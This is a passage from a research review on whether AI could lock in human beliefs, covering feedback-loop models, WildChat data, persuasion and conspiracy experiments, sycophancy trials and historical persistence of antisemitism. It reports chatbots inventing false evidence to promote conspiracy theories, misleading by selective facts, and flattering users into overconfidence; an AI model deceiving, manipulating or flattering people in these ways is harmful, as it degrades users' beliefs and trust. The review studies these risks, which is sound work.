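The prompts make this much less surprising. They tell the simulated people that the authority has expertise and that they themselves are keen to update. The prompts also forbid them to call the issue complex and require an "unambiguous stance". The authority has to pick its answer from the opinions already in the group, and there is no new evidence. Under these instructions the group was almost bound to converge, and the ban on hedging may explain why it converged on extremes. The paper calls for future simulations to include new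 evidence, because a belief is locked in only if people find it hard to incorporate such evidence.

### What people typed to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected over a year through a site that gave access to the models. They removed 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated requests. A language model then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and clustering software arranged these in a hierarchy from specific concepts to broad families.

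The diversity score is based on the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The score is near 1 if such pairs usually share only the trunk, and 0 if they are always identical. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls "value-laden".

This score is very sensitive to repetition. Under its formula, if one pair in a hundred were identical and every other pair completely unrelated, the score in a tree of five million concepts would be about 0.3. It also measures what people mention, not their opinions about it. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides add the same concept to the data, so a surge in messages about one controversy could lower the score even if opinions on it stayed just as divided.

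The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but admit this would not explain such a large gap on value-laden topics.

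Their second test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If training on recent human data drives the loss, the trend should bend downwards at those dates. A regression kink design checks for this by fitting one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then testing whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches for which data exist. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch is doubtful, though, because only two of the six measures show a significant fall there and one points upwards.

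The paper then tested whether the same thing happened to individuals, using the most active 1% of users and controlling for things like language and conversation length. This left between 181 and 272 people, depending on the measure. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Even a clear bend would have other possible explanations. A new version might be better at programming or more reluctant to discuss politics, and people would then change what they asked it. Qiu and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had trained each version on, so they cannot separate these effects from a loop. They say that they aren't sure why the drops occur, and call the results early-stage evidence. They would like randomised trials, which outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.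 For now, the data provide weak evidence that new versions change what people talk about, and almost none about what people believe.

### How fast the AI retrains

People influence each other without AI too, so a fair test compares a society with the loop to one without it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison theoretically. It starts from the DeGroot model, a standard description of social learning in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others they listen to. Everyone receives one noisy signal at the start and no further evidence.

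In this model, everyone ends up with the same opinion whether or not there is an AI, so only the accuracy of that consensus can differ. The best available answer is the plain average of all the initial signals, and the learning gap is the distance between the consensus and that average.

Even without AI, there is a gap because some people have too much influence. Suppose two thirds of a population belong to a majority group, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone from their own group as to someone from the other. The majority's signals then get 78% of the influence on the consensus, when they should get 67%.

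The AI's output a combines its previous output with m, a weighted average of what people currently believe:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

The AI's first output is based on people's original signals. When ρ is near 1, the AI retrains slowly, so its output changes little and continues to reflect what people thought before they influenced each other. An AI that retrains quickly reflects current opinion, including the majority's excess influence.

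Suppose the training data represent the two groups in this same population in proportion to their size. If everyone gives the AI half the weight in their thinking, then by the paper's formula even very fast retraining (ρ = 0.01) brings the majority's influence down to 69%, a large improvement. But if the majority almost ignores the AI (a weight of 1%) while the minority relies on it almost completely (99%), the majority's influence rises to 88% with the same retraining speed, because minority members have replaced what their own group knew with a summary dominated by the majority. With slow retraining (ρ = 0.99), the majority's influence in this lopsided case is 69%.

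The paper's main theorem generalises this. When retraining is faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves on a society without AI at every level of segregation and reliance in the paper. When retraining is slower, some choices do. Acemoglu and colleagues set a demanding standard, since they require an improvement in every case, however lopsided. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a quickly retrained AI that helps most societies and harms a few.

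They also consider replacing the single AI with several local ones, each trained on the people who have first-hand knowledge of a topic. In the model, local systems improve learning on every topic, and a single global system does worse than the local ones on at least one topic. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports the related finding stated in its title. If these results carry over to real societies, one dominant chatbot would be worse than several with different sources, even if the dominant one was the best on average.

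### When people stop learning for themselves

What a society knows could also narrow if people stop finding things out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. When people work on their own problems, they also produce a little general knowledge for everyone else. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online.

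AI agents that give accurate specific advice make this work less necessary. Each person is better off using them, but the by-product dries up. Old general knowledge meanwhile becomes outdated as the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge and e is the effort each person makes, then

1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + λIe(t)] + Σ²

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes each period.

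What happens next depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people change their effort when the reward for it changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse. A smaller stock of general knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, so people make less effort and the stock shrinks further, until nothing is left. A society that starts with enough general knowledge avoids this, but more accurate AI raises the amount it needs, and past a certain accuracy the stock collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, although more accurate AI still lowers the stock.

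This trap is closer to lock-in than a fall in diversity is, because a society that drops below the critical stock does not recover by itself. But an elasticity of 4 is a drastic response, since halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that the central result depends on this number, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. They do cite evidence that people have become less active on the programming site Stack Overflow since they began to ask AI instead, and that Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This evidence supports their claim that people contribute less, but it does not show how far the decline would go.

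The model also assumes that AI cannot discover general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend, according to the critique. In an extension, AI generates some knowledge without human effort. The main conclusions still hold if this is an imperfect substitute for human work, but the worst outcome then leaves society with some general knowledge instead of none. In a blog response, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model replaces the whole population with identical newcomers each period, and argues that including overlapping generations would change the results about stability. Older people who learned a trade before AI can still teach it, which might at least slow a collapse.

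### How alike are the answers?

Loops would narrow beliefs faster if AI models gave everyone much the same answers to begin with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models' open-ended writing is already strikingly uniform and that this threatens human creativity. In its best-known example, it reports that models' responses to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

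In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example in several ways, including having a language model label what each response compared time to, and none of the checks supported the two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same question nearly always resemble each other more than answers to different questions do, even when people write them. Schaeffer and colleagues found this accounts for much of the reported uniformity, but not all of it. They also reliably increased diversity just by changing the prompt, whereas the original paper had concluded that the remedy must come from training. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

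*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures how much models' claims about the world vary, which tells us more about beliefs than metaphors do. This variety has generally increased over time, despite worries about knowledge collapse. Letting a model look up documents before it answers also significantly increased variety. But on topics specific to a country, what models have learned in training reflects English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language. Overall variety could therefore keep rising while the knowledge of some communities stays missing, and users from elsewhere would be unlikely to notice.

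### Fewer opinions or fixed opinions

A shrinking range of opinions can also mean that people have found the truth, and so can the fall in uncertainty that defines lock-in. In the model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people's estimates converge on the right number below the threshold and on a wrong one above it, so someone who measured only the spread of opinion couldn't tell the two cases apart.

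Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in and a weaker condition than lock-in. It may not be a reliable sign, since beliefs can also lock in while people disagree, as in Gooen's story. If each person has a personalised assistant that learns only from them, each pair is a group of two in the model. The pair locks in if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, which happens if the assistant takes the user's confidence at face value and the user trusts the assistant slightly more than themselves. Many such pairs could each lock in to a different opinion.

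A fall in diversity is more worrying on moral questions, because they have no ground truth to check the consensus against. A more direct test on factual questions is to give people good evidence against a belief they share with their AI and measure how much their views change.

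## Does talking to AI move people towards truth or error, and does the change last?

The large experiments on AI and individual opinion don't quite test this. In most of them, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a position, let it talk to someone for about ten minutes, and measure how far that person's opinion moves. Others compare a chatbot that flatters its users with one that doesn't. A few researchers went back to their participants weeks or months later, and these follow-ups are the closest we have to direct evidence on whether changes in belief last.

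### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

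The models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to focus on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had worried many commentators, added less than half a point.

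Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A small open model went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model selected, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change a participant's mind the most. That matched or beat the older GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build an effective persuader, though the companies behind popular chatbots would still have an advantage because they already have the users.

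*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters by 8.3, relative to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours.

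The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

AI could also persuade people to donate money. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity.

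Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested AI on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the research, they asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the candidate being argued for and had more effect on people who didn't. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all three countries shifted towards the candidate they had liked less. In each country, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for someone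 who casually asks an assistant about an election.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct mistakes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a short conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had mostly failed. Follow-up experiments found that the conversations worked mainly because the chatbot presented facts and evidence, and that they still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

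If facts are what change people's minds, AI should struggle to counter conspiracy theories about an event so recent that few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump (472 participants) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 participants). All participants already suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed it with AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to AI about an unrelated topic.

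The conversations still reduced belief in the participant's own theory, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the unrelated chat. The reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the facts alone. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions. This made people less sure of a conspiracy but didn't make them trust the official explanation more, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet.

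How well a correction works also depends on what people think of its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. An adviser could therefore protect its users' beliefs by calling its rivals partisan, without answering their arguments. DR-MAGA does something like this in Gooen's story.

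### Is it easier to persuade people of the truth?

AI that can talk people out of false beliefs might also talk them into new ones. In his 2024 overview for Forethought, Finnveden proposed comparing how good AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything, which he called "asymmetric persuasion". If AI were much better at persuading people of true things, more AI persuasion would tend to make people's beliefs more accurate, and lock-in on false beliefs would be less of a worry. He cited an early test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of the truth.

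Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for such an advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers left out a control group because people in their earlier experiments had barely changed their minds after an unrelated chat. Belief changed as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

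| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

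Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The three newer models in the table, which were allowed to invent evidence, had larger effects that were still about equal in both directions, raising belief by an average of 20 points and lowering it by an average of 20. They were tested on different participants with a slightly different task, so better models may not explain the whole increase over GPT-4o.

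The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to argue in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points as a result. The instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o resist too, though less strongly. It sometimes refused to promote the theory, and its arguments were weaker when it complied.

These results suggest that any advantage for the truth depends mainly on how developers train and instruct their models, because people are bad at spotting falsehoods during a conversation. Telling a model to be accurate isn't a complete safeguard. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when told to use only accurate arguments, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would mostly miss.

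Two of the results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, and no model's increase was statistically significant. If people behave this way on real social media, false beliefs picked up from AI may spread less easily than corrections.

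However, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Trust lock-in would be less likely if people lost confidence in tools that misled them, but in this case they gained confidence.

In their 2025 experiments with political arguments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system built to be as persuasive as possible would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

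The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims in a conversation. In the 2026 experiments against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with the proportion of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

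Models have not become steadily more or less accurate as they have improved. Among models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate, but developers' own training choices can outweigh this effect. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5. Better models are more capable of persuading people of both true and false things, and whether the truth has an advantage seems to depend on what developers allow them to do.

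### Chatbots that agree with their users

Most people who consult a chatbot aren't asking it to change their minds, and it may well tell them they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

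They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to resolve it. The Decoder reports that willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%, and that neither giving the reply a neutral tone nor telling people it came from AI made any difference.

Sycophancy affects political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme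 and more confident views. The researchers warn that AI could create "echo chambers" because people prefer sycophantic chatbots and don't notice the sycophancy. The paper was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it (*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*).

Sycophantic AI can make people overconfident without their reasoning badly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection, in which the assistant shows people examples that fit their hypothesis instead of typical examples from the world.

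Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule that generates numbers. The true rule is "any whole number from 1 to 100", but they suspect "any even number from 1 to 100" and give each rule a 50% chance. A sycophantic assistant shows them only even numbers, because those fit their guess. Each even number has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn under the wrong rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so if they assume the examples are random, each example doubles the odds in favour of the wrong rule. After five examples they are 97% sure of it, although the assistant has shown them nothing false. Five random examples would have had a 31 in 32 chance of including an odd number, which would have ruled out the wrong rule.

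Participants in the paper's experiment also had to guess a rule. The 105 who worked with GPT in its default form became an average of 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, a small change that varied a lot from person to person. People who were shown random examples from the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

But confidence can also rise for good reasons, for example when a chatbot gives someone sound evidence for a correct view. Trials that measure only confidence can't distinguish this from harmful overconfidence.

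Developers could try to train sycophancy out of their models, but they might lose users. Tech Policy Press summarises another paper in which participants consistently rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy. None of these results shows whether sycophancy is rising or falling, since the trials mostly compare agreeable replies with less agreeable ones. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions to each new generation of a company's models.

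### What is left after several months

A shift of ten points doesn't matter much for lock-in if it disappears within weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants from the 2025 experiments again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The 2024 conspiracy study followed people for two months and described its effect as durable.

Costello and colleagues also followed up their experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, but asked about new events rather than the original ones. Two months after the first assassination attempt, another gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had earlier discussed the first attempt with the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk follow-up, about a month after the experiment, had 872 participants. The earlier conversation had no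 detectable effect on their beliefs about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, though their belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower. The researchers call the evidence for such carry-over suggestive.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the original conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same political statements again, and roughly two thirds (2,782 people) did. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. About 14% of the effect remained, though the true figure could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people in the charity experiment another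 £1 about four and a half months later, and found no sign that the first conversation affected how much they donated.

The effect on opinions seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than 14%. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants, but it suggests that a small part of the effect can last long after the first few weeks. The researchers add that a change lasting months is unlikely to come from participants who were just telling them what they wanted to hear.

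When the effect of talking to an AI fades, people move back towards their earlier beliefs, which aren't necessarily closer to the truth. If the AI had corrected a mistake, the mistake may come back.

### Beliefs that last and beliefs that resist evidence

Even if the full 12.9 points had lasted ten months, this would not have shown that anyone's beliefs were locked in. The follow-up measured people's beliefs without giving them a reason to change their minds. A belief that has lasted for years because nobody challenged it can still change quickly when someone does.

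Testing whether people resist correction requires a second step. Suppose AI persuades one group to rate a factual claim at 70, and another group reaches 70 by reading newspapers. Months later, researchers give both groups the same strong evidence against the claim. If the newspaper readers fall to 50 and the AI group falls only to 65, talking to AI has made people harder to correct than reading newspapers did. If both groups fall to 50, talking to AI has changed the belief without making it more rigid.

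The closest evidence comes from the correction at the end of the conspiracy experiments. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. This is good evidence that people can abandon beliefs they have just acquired from AI.

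But the conditions for correction were unusually favourable. Participants had been unsure about the subject, and researchers who knew which claims were false corrected them within the same session. Participants also learned that the source had just deceived them, which is a strong reason to distrust what it said. In most accounts of epistemic lock-in, nobody can announce the deception, and people may have held the belief for years and based other opinions on it.

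Paid participants in a short experiment also differ from people who consult the same AI every day. Some of these differences suggest that the experiments overstate the danger. Few people would voluntarily spend 14 minutes debating public policy with a chatbot, and people ordinarily hear from other sources too. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

Other differences point the opposite way. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, and someone who relies on an adviser every day presumably trusts it. Marchal and colleagues expect future assistants to remember a user's history and preferences for long periods, perhaps years, and to adapt continuously. Personalisation had a small benefit in the 2025 experiments, but it drew on much less information, mainly people's stated opinions and some demographic details. In the 2026 experiments,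 both the human persuaders and the AI were strangers to their listeners, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

Repetition may matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has one conversation a month, that each conversation moves them by 10 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The effect just after each conversation would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points, then drop to about 7 before the next. More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade. But each one might add less than the last, because people would have heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

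If opinions behave like this, an adviser could sustain a belief for decades by repeating its argument, even if the effect of each conversation fades within months. Because the belief would depend on the adviser, a change to the adviser's model could correct it, or replace it with a new error, within a few months.

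## Could fixed beliefs last for centuries?

Over several centuries, people would have many chances to replace the adviser that keeps a false belief alive. Sceptics about long-term planning argue more generally that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out" as later events overwrite them. If they are right, epistemic lock-in would be a problem for a few generations at worst.

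Whether the effects of a fixed belief fade depends on how often something overturns such beliefs. If the chance of this is r each year, a fixed belief lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance that something overturns the belief | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
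| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

A belief in the top row might do great harm, but it would be gone after a tiny part of civilisation's possible future. A belief in the bottom row would probably outlast every institution that exists today. The sceptic's case therefore depends on r staying near the top of the table. People who worry about lasting lock-in need a reason to think AI could push r towards the bottom.

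### The objection as a model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney formalised the objection in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our actions' effects on the very long-run future. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would add an expected 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research into preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe, and the effect would last until something cancelled it.

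Tarsney calls the events that cancel such a difference "exogenous nullifying events", and there are two types. Suppose a campaign saves a society from a false belief. The campaign's effect ends if people later adopt the belief anyway, or on the date when someone would have corrected the belief without the campaign. The r used to decide what to do now has to include both types.

The model multiplies the value of civilisation at each future date, v(t), by the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then, e⁻ʳᵗ, where r is the rate of such events. Adding up the results gives ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt. If v is constant, the total is v/r, so making r ten times smaller makes the total ten times larger. If civilisation instead spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, and its value grows in proportion to the volume it fills, v(t) is proportional to t³ and the total is proportional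 to 1/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller then makes the total 10,000 times larger.

In a talk also called *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney said that longtermism mostly survives the challenge in his model, but that this may depend on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The expected duration of a fixed belief can similarly depend on an unlikely value of r. Suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 1% a year and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.0001%. The expected duration is then (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10,100 years, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely case. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on averages like that.

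People who think the effects of our actions fade over time often make an exception for human extinction, because it is permanent. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly change which civilisation lives here, and he suggests this could make it something like 75% less valuable than it first appears. Preventing an AI takeover also matters in the long run only if a civilisation run by AI would be predictably worse than one run by humans. This doesn't show that beliefs last, but people who work on AI takeover for the sake of the far future already assume we can sometimes predict which civilisation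 would be better, so they can't dismiss lasting beliefs on the ground that we never can.

### Six hundred years of antisemitism

History offers some evidence about r. When the Black Death reached Germany, people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and in many towns they murdered the Jewish residents. The pope intervened and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared the accusation false, but the killing continued. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) compared 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars. Pogroms took place in 235 of them in 1348–50.

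In the 1920s people attacked Jews in 19 of the 232 towns that had a medieval pogrom and for which records exist, but in only 1 of 88 towns without one. The Nazi Party's average vote share in 1928 was 4.0% in the first group and 2.7% in the second. Few Jews lived in Germany between about 1550 and the seventeenth century, so in many places the hostility must have survived for generations with no Jews living there. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that plays, church sculptures and festivals helped preserve it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968.

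Hostility toward Jews outlasted the reasons people gave for it. After the First World War, antisemites mostly accused Jews of war profiteering and of causing Germany's defeat, although the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* still printed stories about ritual murder. So correcting a single false claim may achieve little if people keep the hostility and find another way to justify it.

Yet this is a long way from lock-in. A town that had a pogrom in 1349 had about an 8% chance of another in the 1920s, compared with about 1% for a town that hadn't. Even with population and religion included, the main statistical model explains only about 5% of the variation in where the attacks of the 1920s happened. That figure probably understates how well the attitude itself lasted, because such attacks were rare, but the pogroms of 1349 still don't explain most of what happened in these towns.

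The link was essentially zero in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Germany, and much weaker in cities that grew fast after 1750. Migration drove that growth, whereas before 1820 newcomers made up only about 2% of the population per generation in the few regions with figures. Hatred was no more likely to persist in remote towns than in others. Its persistence seems to have depended on whether outsiders settled in a town and raised children there.

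### Is the pattern real?

Some economists doubt studies like this one because neighbouring towns tend to be similar, so 325 towns provide much less evidence than 325 independent observations would. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) illustrates the problem by simulating 250 towns with two unrelated variables that each vary smoothly across the map. An ordinary test should find a significant relationship between such variables about 5% of the time, but it found one in 38% of the simulations.

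They then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 studies of historical persistence, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours. Only 2 of the 30 stayed significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value for the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote rose from 0.012 to 0.07, which means that if there were no real link, one at least this strong would still appear about 7% of the time. An earlier paper by Kelly, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

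Conley and Kelly warn that a loss of significance does not prove that nothing persisted, since the data may be too poor to tell. They also tested only the Nazi vote, not the pogroms of the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth had tried to account for geography by comparing each town with its nearest neighbours, typically about 20 miles away, and the difference in pogroms remained about 8 percentage points. That comparison removes many regional differences, but it does not fully answer the worry about the estimate's precision. In *Persistence* (2020), a survey of the field, Voth admits that researchers often misattribute effects and search for significant results, but he concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study when it breaks down.

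The German case seems to be decent evidence that hostile attitudes can outlast many generations in places few people move to, but poor evidence about how common this is. No historical study could settle the larger question, because a belief with r = 0.01% has a 94% chance of surviving 600 years and one with r = 0.0001% has a 99.9% chance. Finding that a belief survived would hardly help to distinguish between the two rates.

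### Why AI might make change rarer

MacAskill doesn't think the past is a good guide here. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot. He argues that advanced AI could remove several of the things that have kept societies changing. However, most of his examples concern values or power, and it takes further argument to show that beliefs about facts could become fixed too.

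MacAskill's central example is an institution that AI enforces. The dominant power after the arrival of AGI might write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. Either that AGI would run the country, or every military and police robot would follow the constitution and block attempts to build robots that don't. The rulers would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

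The copies make accidental loss very unlikely. If each of five sites has an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original, since every copy would contain it.

An institution of this kind fixes rules and goals, and would leave people free to learn new facts unless the constitution banned certain research or teaching. But a law can be based on a factual mistake. If the constitution said that only biological beings count as persons, the system might go on enforcing this, and harming digital minds, long after everyone had accepted that some of them were conscious.

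Very long lives would mainly entrench rulers, rather than beliefs. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later her successor Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Policy could change that much because monarchs died. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who lives forever can still change his mind about facts. But longer lives would make beliefs somewhat more persistent if Max Planck was right that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them.

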